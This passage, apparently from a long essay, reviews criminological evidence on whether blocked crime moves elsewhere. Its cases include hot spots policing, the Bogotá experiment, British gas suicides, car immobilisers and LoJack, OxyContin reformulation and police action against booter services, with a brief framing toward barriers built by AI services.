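The control area can change the result substantially. Suppose the counts for A and B are the same, but crime in C fell from 1,000 to 900 over the same period. Without the scheme, A would presumably also have fallen by a tenth, to 180, so the scheme prevented only 60 crimes. B should have fallen to 270 but had 315, an excess of 45. The quotient is now −0.75. An evaluator who ignored the general trend would report that a fifth of the prevented crime had moved to B, when the true share was three quarters.

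The quotient can be misleading, as it was when Ratcliffe and Breen applied it to a seven-week police operation in Camden, New Jersey. During the operation, violent crime rose by 7.7% in the patrolled area and 6.6% in the rest of the city, and fell by more than half in the neighbouring area. The patrols had made almost no difference to violent crime in their own area, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. The result was −108.5, which would indicate extreme displacement according to the table.

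Ratcliffe and Breen seem mistaken to interpret the result for vehicle crime during the operation, 2.3, as strong diffusion. Vehicle crime fell by 43.6% across the rest of the city but only slightly in the patrolled and neighbouring areas, so both did worse than the control. Dividing one poor result by another gave a positive number. Bowers and Johnson had warned against looking for displacement when the scheme has not worked.

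The quotient also does not test whether a result could be due to chance. In the seven weeks after the Camden operation, violent crime was 23.1% lower than before it in the target area and 34.6% lower next door, giving a quotient of 2.9. Those percentages are consistent with a fall from 13 incidents to 10 in the target area and from 26 to 17 next door. Ratcliffe and Breen recommend testing the raw counts first, but with counts this small, a few more or fewer incidents would change the result.

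Choosing the neighbouring area is also difficult. If it is too large, unrelated crime obscures any effect. If it is too small, displaced crime falls in the control area, which conceals the displacement and makes the scheme look more successful than it was. In Camden, officers estimated how far a displaced offender would travel, and the evaluators took account of rivers, parks and gang territories. Ratcliffe and Breen also point out that the most likely destination may not be adjacent, since an offender driven out of one housing project may cross an industrial district to reach another.

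### A study designed to find displacement

Most of these evaluations were designed to test whether a scheme worked, and checked for displacement afterwards. A study in Jersey City, New Jersey, was designed mainly to measure displacement. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) describes intensive policing at two small sites, one known for prostitution and the other for drugs and violence. Around each site, the researchers marked out two rings of streets that received no extra policing. They chose sites where displacement would be easy to see, with some crime in the surrounding streets but not so much that displaced crime would go unnoticed. They also chose crimes that people commit for money, because they expected those offenders to feel pressure to continue.

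Trained observers made more than 6,000 observations, each covering a single street block for 20 minutes. Activity at the prostitution site fell by almost 70% in the first month, from about three incidents per observation to one. It also fell in the surrounding rings, by between 38% and 64% depending on the ring and period, after adjustment for the citywide trend. At the other site, drug activity fell by 55% in the first month. It also fell in the rings there, but from a low starting level, and the adjusted falls were not statistically significant at the 5% threshold.

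Interviews with people arrested at the sites helped explain why so few had moved. Most lived nearby and felt safer where they knew people. Dealers expected violence if they tried to sell on someone else's territory. Only three prostitutes (9.7%) and six people arrested at the drug site (11.8%) said they had taken their activities elsewhere. These figures probably understate movement, because the police had arrested the interviewees inside the target areas, so people who had left for good were less likely to be included.

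The study has two other weaknesses. It had no comparison sites, only citywide figures on calls to the police, so something else may have caused part of the fall. More importantly for AI, Weisburd and colleagues found that it was not uncommon for offenders to stay where they were and change their methods. Prostitutes, for example, often began arranging to meet clients in advance to avoid the street. An observer on the pavement would have recorded each of those arrangements as one fewer incident, so some of the measured reduction was displacement. Moving off the street may still have benefited residents.

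The policing also did more than block opportunities. At the drug site, prosecutors pursued 21 repeat violent offenders and tried to keep them in jail before trial. Offenders in jail couldn't commit crimes in the surrounding streets either, which may explain some of the diffusion. The paper that first reported the results, *Does crime just move around the corner?* (2006), limits its conclusion to markets for drugs and prostitution.

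### Pooled results from policing

Meta-analysis combines the measured effects of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones, which avoids some of the problems of counting studies. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) pooled 16 studies. Crime fell significantly where the police concentrated their efforts. In neighbouring areas, the average change leaned towards diffusion but was not statistically significant, so it could have been zero.

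Results for larger areas are similar. A 2014 analysis of 20 studies of schemes in medium-sized and large areas found that crime fell overall, with no significant displacement or diffusion. An evaluation of the New Deal for Communities, a British programme for deprived neighbourhoods, examined 383 zones around those neighbourhoods. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, it found diffusion in 23% of the zones, displacement in 2%, and neither in the rest.

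Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, collected 65 studies, containing 78 tests, of hot spots policing, which concentrates officers on the few small places where much of a city's crime occurs. They could pool 40 measurements of displacement (crime moving nearby) or diffusion (crime also falling nearby), of which 29 leaned towards diffusion and 11 towards displacement. The average was a diffusion effect of 0.086 standard deviations, compared with a direct effect of 0.132 in the hot spots themselves. Both effects are small by the conventions of social science, but statistically significant (p < 0.001). Only one study, a trial of foot patrols in Philadelphia, found statistically significant displacement, and those patrols still prevented more violent crime than they displaced.

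An average can also combine opposite effects within a single operation. When police saturated part of Newark, New Jersey, with patrols, violence as a whole fell in the surrounding block, but robbery moved there and into the hours when the operation was not running. *When Crime Moves Where Does It Go?* (Hatten and Piza, 2022) found more of the displaced robberies on streets with bus stops. This fits the rational-choice view reasonably well, since robbers need people to rob and bus stops provide them.

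### Bogotá

The largest experiment on this subject had less encouraging results. In 2016, Bogotá randomly assigned 1,919 stretches of street with moderate to high crime to receive about twice the usual police patrols, better lighting and cleaning, both, or neither. The median study of hot spots policing had treated fewer than 30 places. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) tracked reported crime for eight months on these streets and on nearly 78,000 others within 250 metres.

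Extra patrols and services prevented an estimated 101 crimes on the streets that received them, but an estimated 914 additional crimes occurred nearby. Property crime accounted for the increase, and violent crime appeared to fall.

| | Estimated net change in reported crimes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | +813 | −914 to +1,926 |
| Property crime | +990 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent crime | −177 | −894 to +347 |
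| Homicide and sexual assault | −60 | −176 to +56 |

A confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, and all four include zero. The experiment therefore did not establish that crime rose, or even that property crime did. The evidence that the two kinds of crime responded differently is a little stronger, since a difference that large would appear by chance 7% of the time. Blattman and colleagues suggest that someone who plans to steal will do so on another street, while someone who misses the moment for a fight may not look for another one.

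If the central estimates are right, nine crimes appeared nearby for each one prevented, which is hard to explain as offenders moving. Error in one or both estimates is a more likely explanation. The estimated effect of patrols on a nearby street was only about 0.017 extra crimes in eight months, but multiplying it by 52,000 streets gives a large total. The estimate also depended on how the researchers modelled proximity. When they counted the treated streets within 250 metres, rather than recording only whether there were any, the estimated increase in crime became a decrease.

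Blattman and colleagues emphasise that their results rule out a fall of more than 2–3% in the city's total crime, and the published version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), puts the limit at 2%. This is weaker evidence against the interventions than it sounds, because only 882 streets received any treatment. Untreated streets in the experiment averaged 0.743 reported crimes over the eight months. At that rate, eliminating all crime on the treated streets would have prevented about 655 crimes, or roughly 1.6% of the city's total. The limit does rule out a large diffusion of benefits to untreated streets, which the city had been led to expect.

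The two research groups have criticised each other's evidence. Braga and colleagues, who included Bogotá in their review, argue that the experimental streets were so close together that the treatment probably affected the comparison streets too. They also object that the study grouped robbery, which is violent, with theft. Blattman and colleagues had anticipated the first problem and compared streets at different distances to address it. They argue that many of the studies in the earlier meta-analyses look implausibly precise. In a 2014 version of the hot spots review, eight of 13 estimates for neighbouring areas had less than a one in a thousand chance of arising by luck, even though most of the studies covered few places. The Bogotá estimates never reached that precision, despite covering far more streets.

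That is a serious criticism. If the original studies understated their uncertainty, pooling them does not correct it, and the average could be further from the truth than its narrow margin of error implies. Still, one city's imprecise result isn't enough to overturn dozens of studies that mostly point the other way. There is good evidence that policing a hot spot does not usually move all of its crime to nearby areas. It is less certain whether crime in those areas typically falls or rises a little, and property crime may well rise.

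### Where displaced crime could go unnoticed

Most of these studies would miss crime that moved far away. Familiarity decay makes long moves less likely, but not impossible, and displaced crime that spreads over a wide area is nearly undetectable. Crime counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the count, so a district with 10,000 crimes a year could easily have 100 more or fewer. In the worked example, all 80 prevented crimes could have moved into such a district without anyone noticing the increase. Barr and Pease, whom Braga and colleagues quote, concluded for this reason that no study, however massive, was likely to settle the matter. The problem is equally serious for diffusion, which can also spread too thinly to measure.

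Offenders can also switch to crimes that rarely appear in crime statistics. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives shoplifting and internet fraud as examples. In every study described here, a street robber who switched to online fraud would look the same as one who had stopped offending.

Of the 78 tests that Braga and colleagues collected, 32 did not measure displacement or diffusion in any form. Hatten and Piza suspect that these missing results, together with journals' preference for successful schemes, leave a "dark figure" of unreported displacement. The direct effects show some sign of that preference. Published articles on hot spots policing reported an average reduction of 0.200 standard deviations, compared with 0.060 in theses, reports and unpublished papers. Nobody knows whether displacement was greater in the tests that did not measure it, but the averages come from a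 selected group.

Follow-up is usually short as well. The Camden evaluation ended seven weeks after the patrols did, and many others lasted only a few months. That may be too short for a burglar to learn a new technique, though it gives a dealer time to try the next corner. One evaluation tracked burglars' methods after gates were installed across the alleys behind houses. Burglars increasingly got in through the front or by other routes, though this change did not appear immediately. Total burglary in the area still fell substantially.

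## When does a barrier displace offending, and when does it reduce it?

Barriers vary widely in their effects, and averages over many schemes hide this. Some have reduced offending for decades, while others have displaced most of it or replaced it with something worse. The most informative cases are natural experiments, in which a barrier was introduced suddenly, or only for some places or products, so researchers could compare offending with and without it.

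### What makes one crime a substitute for another

In their 1987 rational-choice paper *Understanding Crime Displacement*, Cornish and Clarke argued that each kind of crime has "choice-structuring properties", the features that matter to someone deciding whether to commit it. For thefts of cash, they include the likely takings, the skill and planning required, the risk of arrest, and whether the thief has to confront a victim. An offender blocked from one crime will probably switch only to another whose properties suit the same aims and abilities. Shoplifting and mugging both bring in money, but a shoplifter who can't face threatening anyone would not switch to mugging.

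The properties that matter depend on the offender as well as the crime. A joyrider wants a car that starts quickly and may not care which one. A professional thief with an order for parts needs a particular model and will work harder to get it. A better lock may therefore stop the joyrider but only redirect the professional.

This reasoning can become circular. If offenders switch, an analyst can always say afterwards that the two crimes shared the right properties, and if they don't, that the crimes didn't share them. Analysts can test the idea only if they list the properties before the barrier goes up.

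### Removing poisonous gas from British homes

The best-known evidence that a barrier can prevent strongly motivated acts comes from research on suicide. In the 1960s and 1970s, the British gas industry gradually replaced its poisonous household supply with non-poisonous gas. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none by 1975.

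Clarke and Mayhew concluded that if removing one means of suicide can prevent suicides even though other means remain, then removing opportunities should also prevent crimes, most of which have weaker motives.

Some people apparently did turn to other methods, but the number calculated depends on the years compared. Lester's review in *Controlling Crime Facilitators* gives figures for a longer period. Between 1958 and 1977, gas suicides fell from 2,637 to 8, while suicides by all other methods rose from 2,661 to 3,936. If the change in the gas supply caused that whole rise, 1,275 of the 2,629 gas suicides it prevented were displaced to other methods, and d (the number displaced for each one prevented) was 0.48. The same calculation for 1963 to 1975 gives a d of only about 0.1. Neither figure is a proper estimate, because nobody knows how suicides by other methods would have changed if the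 gas had stayed poisonous. If they would have risen anyway, as suicides did elsewhere in Europe, the true d is lower.

People of different ages and sexes also responded differently. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell in every group as the supply became less toxic, but that other suicides generally rose, markedly so in some groups. A later analysis, *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (2000), found that an increase in one other method partly offset the gains among women and younger men. Among older men, who benefited most, suicides by nearly all the remaining methods fell too. That is good evidence against switching in this group, but it also suggests that something else was reducing suicide among them, so the change in the gas supply may not explain the whole decline.

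Other countries had less clear results. In Scotland, according to the review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, gas suicides fell from 4.21 to 0.21 per 100,000 people between 1962 and 1975, but the overall suicide rate fell only from 9.10 to 8.16. A rise in suicides by other methods offset about three quarters of the drop in gas suicides. *Crime as Opportunity* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1989) replied that suicide was already increasing in Scotland and the Netherlands, which masked the benefit. Lester's own later studies support this argument for Scotland, where they found no apparent displacement, but not for the Netherlands, where they found some. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 systematic reviews of restrictions on various methods, only 14 of which had looked at whether people turned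 to other places or methods.

Switching methods does not always lead to another death, because the alternative may be less lethal. According to *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, the effect of a restriction depends on how lethal both methods are and on the person's intent. After Sri Lanka restricted dangerous pesticides, suicides by another method increased, but by much less than poisonings fell, so the overall rate dropped markedly.

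Clarke and Mayhew's inference from suicide to crime is weaker than it looks. The new gas supply eventually reached every home, so nobody could look for a home with the old supply, but a thief who meets a better lock can often find a worse one. A suicidal crisis may also pass, while a thief's need for money recurs, and thieves can learn from failure and teach each other. How long a motive lasts may matter more for displacement than how strong it is.

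Evidence on homicide gives the argument some support. Lester's studies found that American regions with more guns had more gun homicides but not correspondingly fewer homicides by other means, which suggests little switching between weapons. The same kind of comparison did show some switching for suicide. However, these are correlations, and regions with many guns differ in other ways.

### Steering locks and engine immobilisers

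From January 1971, all new cars in England had steering column locks, while older cars did not. Thieves in London appear to have responded by targeting older cars. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* compares car thefts recorded in London before and after the change.

| | 1969 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| New cars | 192 | 47 |
| Older cars | 725 | 871 |
| All cars | 917 | 918 |

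Thefts of new cars fell by 145 and thefts of older cars rose by 146, as the hydraulic view would predict. But two years of figures from one city can't show whether thefts of older cars would have risen anyway. The figures also date from a time when most cars still lacked the lock. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) attributes a fall of about a third in US vehicle theft between 1970 and the early 1980s to the spread of similar locks. The fall did not last, because thieves learned to defeat the locks.

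Electronic engine immobilisers, which prevent a car from starting without its own key, were harder to defeat. A 1995 European Union rule made them compulsory in new cars from October 1998, and many manufacturers complied early. The share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used this sudden change to study thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008. It compared cars built before and after the device became standard, allowing for each car's age, model and year of manufacture. Because the rule applied to new cars whether or not their owners worried about theft, cautious buyers should not have distorted the comparison much.

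They reported that the immobiliser reduced a car's risk of theft by 72% and that the risk for older cars without one rose by 26%, leaving a net reduction of 46%. The estimate for older cars was imprecise. There was no sign that thieves had moved on to motorcycles, which became less likely to be stolen over the same period.

The percentages need correcting because the study modelled the logarithm of the theft rate. A coefficient of −0.72 means that the theft rate was e^−0.72, or 49%, of the rate for comparison cars, a fall of 51% rather than 72%. Part of that gap existed because thieves had turned to the comparison cars. The other two coefficients, converted in the same way, imply that the risk rose by 30% for older cars and fell by 37% for protected cars, compared with before the change. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives a net reduction of 40%. It estimates that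 manufacturers had to fit immobilisers to 34 cars, at €50 each, to prevent one theft, a cost of €1,700.

The effect on total theft depends on how many cars have the device. Suppose that all cars start with the same risk, and that the converted estimates hold at any level of coverage. If 90% of cars have immobilisers, total theft is 0.9 × 0.63 + 0.1 × 1.30 = 0.70 of its old level, a fall of 30%. If only half do, the fall is less than 4%. Real displacement would change as coverage grew, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show that a device can protect its owners well and still do little to reduce total theft until most cars have it. By 2010, almost 90% of Dutch cars had an immobiliser.

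Farrell thinks even the published figure is too low. Some Dutch cars had immobilisers several years before the study began, and the study left out sports and luxury cars, which thieves targeted heavily. Displacement to older cars would also shrink as owners scrapped them.

American data suggest that immobilisers work. General Motors began installing them in 1986, starting with models that thieves favoured. Annual thefts of the models that received them fell from an average of 9.53 per 1,000 new cars in 1983–88 to 2.09 in 1992–95. The rate for similar American models without them barely changed, from 4.46 to 4.30. Thefts of Chryslers and Hondas did rise in the early years, probably because some thieves switched to them. Farrell concludes that immobilisers caused the entire 80% fall in American vehicle theft between 1990 and 2020. That is plausible, but a comparison of selected models up to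 1995 can't establish it.

The Dutch results also fit the distinction between joyriders and professionals. Judging by Van Ours and Vollaard's coefficients, immobilisers cut thefts by about half for the two cheapest classes of car and by less than 30% for mid-range cars. The 15% fall for executive cars was not statistically significant. Professionals could still take an expensive car by stealing its keys or towing it away, which a joyrider looking for a quick ride home usually wouldn't bother to do.

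Thieves eventually found ways around some immobilisers, and manufacturers replaced them with better ones. When a security flaw left certain Hyundai and Kia cars easy to steal in the 2020s, thefts of those cars surged until the companies began to fix it. A barrier's effect in its first few years is therefore a reliable guide to its later effect only if someone maintains it.

### Hidden and visible trackers

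LoJack, an American tracking system, shows that the same device can protect other people's cars or endanger them. It is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If a thief takes the car, the police or the company can switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal.

LoJack is a tracking device hidden inside a car, so thieves in the United States couldn't tell which cars had it. Ayres and Levitt, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, reasoned that if a hidden device deters theft of one car, it must also deter theft of others that look the same. Their study found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack became available. According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from NBER, an American economic research organisation, every three units installed in central cities prevented about one theft a year. Other crimes did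 not change appreciably, so there was little sign that car thieves had switched to them.

NBER also reports that thefts fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after LoJack arrived. These figures are weaker evidence of LoJack's effect because General Motors was fitting immobilisers to its most frequently stolen models during the same years.

In Mexico, by contrast, thieves could tell which cars had the device. Ford had it installed in certain new models in certain states, first in a small trial in 1999 and then more widely from 2002, and its dealers advertised which models had it. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) compared thefts across states, models and years, and found that the theft risk for protected cars fell by about 55%. But most of the prevented thefts were replaced by thefts of unprotected cars in nearby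 states.

The size of that displacement is uncertain. Gonzalez-Navarro's 2013 journal version estimates a 48% fall in thefts of protected cars, with thefts elsewhere replacing only 18% of those prevented. On those figures, the scheme displaced some thefts but reduced the total.

Gonzalez-Navarro's model of a thief's decision explains why visibility matters. A thief steals a car if

B × (1 − P) − J × P ≥ C,

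where B is what the car will fetch, P is the chance of failure, J is the cost to the thief of going to jail, and C is the cost of the effort involved. Suppose that B is $1,000 and J is $5,000, and that the chance of failure is 5% for an ordinary car and 90% for one with a tracker. An ordinary car is then worth $700 to a thief, before the cost of effort.

If 2% of cars have hidden trackers, a thief's chance of failing with a car picked at random rises to 6.7%, and the car's expected value to the thief falls from $700 to about $600. Thieves will no longer steal a car that takes between $600 and $700 worth of effort, whether or not it has a tracker. If thieves can recognise the protected cars, they will avoid them, but each of the others is still worth $700, so someone who had planned to steal a protected car can take a different one.

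Hidden trackers are especially risky for people who handle many stolen cars. If 2% of cars have one, a workshop that dismantles 50 stolen cars a year has a 64% chance of receiving at least one tracker, and one that dismantles 100 has an 87% chance. In Los Angeles alone, police found 53 such workshops by following LoJack trackers. Closing a workshop removes a buyer for every car thief in the area, including those who have never stolen a car with a tracker.

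The Mexican car thefts also illustrate choice-structuring properties. In the states with LoJack, thefts of other cars did not change significantly. Thefts rose in nearby states, most strongly for the models that came with trackers elsewhere, but the increase did not extend to distant states. The thieves, or the people who bought from them, seem to have cared more about the model than the place, and were willing to travel for it, but not very far.

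Owners of the marked models had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service after the first year, and only 40% of three-year-old cars were still covered. Thieves avoided the three-year-old cars about as much as new ones, presumably because they couldn't tell which owners had paid.

Dutch immobilisers may have had a similar effect. The last cars built without one had lower theft rates than earlier unprotected cars, perhaps because they looked most like the protected ones. Van Ours and Vollaard lacked the data to confirm this.

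Hiding a barrier also has drawbacks. A hidden barrier protects others only if offenders know that some targets have it, and a tracker may help catch a thief only after the owner has been without the car for a while. Individuals also have little reason to pay for one. NBER reports that LoJack owners and their insurers received less than 10% of its total benefit, so too few people bought it. A visible device can create the opposite incentive, because buyers gain protection partly by making their neighbours more attractive targets.

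### Hijackers with different aims

In January 1973, American airports began to screen all passengers with metal detectors. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined what happened to other forms of terrorism, using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical model that allows a change in one kind of attack to affect the others. Hijackings fell after screening began, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. Similarly, stronger security at embassies reduced the number of attacks in which terrorists seized a building, but assassinations eventually rose.

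Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, analysed 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide between 1931 and 2003 to see whether attempts became less frequent after new security measures. The measures significantly reduced only the hijackings unconnected with terrorism.

The two studies disagree about whether security deterred terrorist hijackers. Dugan and her colleagues' result does not prove that there was no effect, because terrorists carried out only a minority of hijackings, which makes an effect on them harder to detect. Screening also coincided with a February 1973 agreement between the United States and Cuba on hijackers, many of whom had been trying to get to Cuba, and the agreement may account for some of the fall.

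Still, the contrast makes sense if the hijackers differed in what they could do instead. Someone who wanted a free trip to Cuba needed an aircraft, and screening covered nearly every flight from the United States. A terrorist group that wanted hostages or publicity could target diplomats and business people on the ground, so even universal passenger screening covered only some of its options.

Counting attacks also leaves out how harmful each one was. An extra kidnapping may do less harm than the hijacking of a plane with a hundred passengers, but an assassination kills someone who might have survived a hijacking. Enders and Sandler's results are good evidence of displacement, but they don't show whether the displacement was malign.

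### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a prescription opioid painkiller that many Americans misused in the 2000s. In August 2010, its manufacturer replaced it with a version designed to be harder to misuse. Misuse of the drug fell, but heroin was a close substitute.

*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the reformulation. They increased more in areas where people already had greater access to heroin and prescription opioids. Evans and colleagues estimated that, overall, one heroin death replaced each opioid death the new version prevented.

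Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) compared states in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* and found that heroin deaths rose faster after 2010 where more people had previously misused OxyContin. This makes it less likely that the national increase came from a coincidental expansion of the heroin trade, because that expansion would have to have followed the same geographical pattern.

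Deaths could have stayed the same even if most people who misused OxyContin didn't switch to heroin. In the formula introduced earlier, the net effect is zero when d × s equals 1. Suppose only one in five switched, but heroin was five times as likely to kill them. The added heroin deaths would then equal the OxyContin deaths prevented. A study that counted how many people stopped misusing OxyContin would still have made the new version look like a success.

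The damage may have grown over time. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) found that overdose deaths later grew faster in states more exposed to the reformulation, as illegal drug markets expanded and began to sell other substances. Users blocked by the reformulation had become customers of those markets, which could then supply people who had never used OxyContin.

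The new version may also have kept some people from ever becoming dependent, but this benefit is harder to measure because any drop in deaths would appear only years later. The longer-run findings suggest that any such benefit was too small to offset the growth of the illegal market. The change might have worked better with enough treatment for people already dependent, because treatment would have weakened their motive while the new version blocked the opportunity.

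### Conditions that affect the outcome

These cases suggest five conditions to check before predicting the effect of a new barrier, including one built by an AI company.

| Condition | A barrier prevents more harm when | It prevents less, or adds harm, when |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of motive | The need or impulse passes | The need persists or keeps returning |
| Nearness and quality of the substitute | Alternatives require new skills, contacts or long journeys | An alternative within reach serves the same aim |
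| Visibility of the barrier | Offenders can't tell which targets it protects | Offenders can recognise the protected targets and avoid them |
| Breadth of coverage | It protects nearly every suitable target, and stays in place | Many easy targets remain, or offenders can wait for it to end |
| Harm of the substitute | Offenders who switch do less damage | Offenders who switch do more damage |

The harm of the substitute determines s, the relative harm of the offending that returns. The other conditions mainly affect d. A poor substitute can lower both d and s, because fewer people switch to it and those who do switch do less harm.

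No single condition determines whether a barrier displaces offending or reduces it. A strong motive leads to displacement only if the offender has an alternative, and a close substitute matters little to someone who has lost interest. Visibility is a problem mainly when coverage is incomplete. A thief who can see which cars have immobilisers can pick out the unprotected ones when half the cars lack them, but gains little once nearly every car has one.

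Coverage also has to last. Some offenders wait for a temporary measure to end, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 48* points out, and this may be easier than moving somewhere unfamiliar. A burglar can wait for a police crackdown to finish, for example, but the change to non-poisonous household gas was permanent.

The list has the same weakness as choice-structuring properties, since it comes from cases whose results were already known. It does not weight the conditions, and some cases have more than one possible explanation. Before 2010, for example, an analyst might have noted that the new OxyContin would replace the old one nationwide and predicted a large fall in deaths. The prediction would have failed because coverage had to be judged across all the opioids a dependent person could obtain, including heroin, which the manufacturer did not control.

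## Does crime move more easily online?

Most research on displacement is about street crime, where moving means learning an unfamiliar place. Online, people may be able to find a similar website with one search. If distance keeps street crime from moving, blocked online crime should return faster and more completely than street crime does, and studies of policing would be a poor guide to what people do when an AI service blocks them.

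Even when distance doesn't matter, moving takes effort. A buyer has to find a seller who delivers, and a seller who moves has to persuade buyers to follow. Some online crime is easier to measure than street crime, because websites record sales, visits and attacks automatically.

### Opportunity without a meeting

Situational prevention draws on routine activity theory, which Cohen and Felson proposed in 1979. In this theory, a crime requires a likely offender and a suitable target to meet when nobody capable of protecting the target is present. Online, the two don't have to be in the same place at the same time. A fraudulent email can come from another continent and sit in an inbox for days before the target reads it.

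The criminologist Majid Yar contested the use of routine activity theory online in 2005, but a 2016 study by Leukfeldt and Yar partly supported the theory, according to *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026). In the study's large survey of Dutch victims, people who were more visible online were more likely to suffer cybercrime, as the theory predicts, but technical protection such as antivirus software made almost no difference. Because the study surveyed victims, it can't show where offenders go after they are blocked.

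Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) argue in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* that online crime happens in places too. They define a "cyberplace" by its location, state and function, and include websites, services and software. They hope to identify the cyberplaces most likely to attract crime, as police identify hot spots. The paper proposes this research but does not test the idea. If offenders do grow used to particular sites, displacement makes them give up that familiarity, even though no physical distance is involved.

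Some evidence against online displacement is weaker than it appears. UNODC's teaching module cites a study of pimps who advertised on Backpage and Craigslist, which found that law enforcement did not displace their use of those sites. But a pimp who keeps advertising on the same site hasn't stopped either, so the finding could mean that enforcement had little effect.

### Attacks for hire

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's connection with traffic until it stops working. A subscription typically costs $10 to $20 a month, and customers need almost no technical skill. Some use booters to knock opponents out of online games. Booters are therefore a good test of how casual offenders react when a cheap service disappears.

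Collier, Thomas and colleagues examined police action against booters between June 2016 and April 2019 in *Booting the Booters*. They counted attacks with decoy machines that attackers unknowingly used to relay traffic, and used the season and the long-term trend to estimate how many attacks to expect each week. Attacks fell well below the expected level in five periods, each of which matched a known event.

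| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Attacks prevented, in weeks of normal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing in the vDOS booter case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police close the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing in the Mirai botnet case, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
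| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The last column multiplies each fall by its duration. Collier and colleagues rated the FBI's operation the most effective, but on this measure the closure of part of a forum had a larger effect. After a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent, HackForums, a large English-language hacking site, removed the section where booters advertised. The booters' own websites could stay online, but customers lost the place where they found and compared them. A replacement forum opened a few months later. It had almost 800 members when it closed in April 2018, and later forums with the same name did not become popular.

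The researchers looked for unusual falls first and then matched them to events, so some of the matches may be coincidences. The matches to the two court cases are the most doubtful, because other sentencings had no detectable effect.

The FBI's operation displaced some customers but still reduced attacks for a time. It closed two of the three largest booters. Although the third eventually held about 60% of the market, total attacks stayed well below the expected level for ten weeks. An influx of displaced customers can overwhelm a small booter. Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. Some booters also seem to have switched to a type of attack that the decoys couldn't record. From March, the totals that booters published kept rising while the decoys' count levelled off. An evaluator using only the decoys would have mistaken this change of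 method for a lasting reduction.

Police action can also provoke new offences. After police closed Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

Another measure worked without closing any websites. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that warned people searching for booters that attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than in the previous year. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the campaign ended. Collier and colleagues think the adverts mainly kept newcomers out, which would explain why there was little to displace. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

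The other measure was PayPal's closure of accounts linked to booters. Only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to bitcoin, so vDOS lost most of these customers over a minor inconvenience. Some of them may have gone to another booter, so the share who gave up altogether was probably lower than 89%.

A much larger operation began in December 2022, when the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that 25 of the 48 came back, half of those within 19 hours. But the returning sites received 80–90% fewer visits than the originals. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% and recovered within about six weeks. Part of that fall may have been seasonal, because attacks often dip around Christmas.

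Most customers hadn't followed their old booter to its new address, but the number of attacks soon returned to its earlier level. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over the business or that customers changed methods. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, had also survived. The operation would have looked like a lasting success if judged only by visits to the seized and returning sites, so it was important to count attacks as well.

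In May 2023, the FBI seized the web addresses of 11 booters, nine of which it had seized before. All 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours, and attacks did not measurably fall. Vu and colleagues say that attacks recovered about as quickly after the 2022 operation as after the 2018 one, but Collier and colleagues had put the 2018 recovery at ten weeks or more. If Collier and colleagues are right, attacks recovered faster after the 2022 operation, even though it was larger.

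### Darknet drug markets

Darknet markets are websites that people visit using software that hides their location. They mostly sell illegal drugs. Buyers can't go to the police about a dishonest seller, so they rely heavily on ratings from earlier customers.

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) used bitcoin payments to follow 31 large markets between 2013 and 2019. Police raids and scams abruptly closed 24 of them, but total trade fell only temporarily because users quickly moved to other markets.

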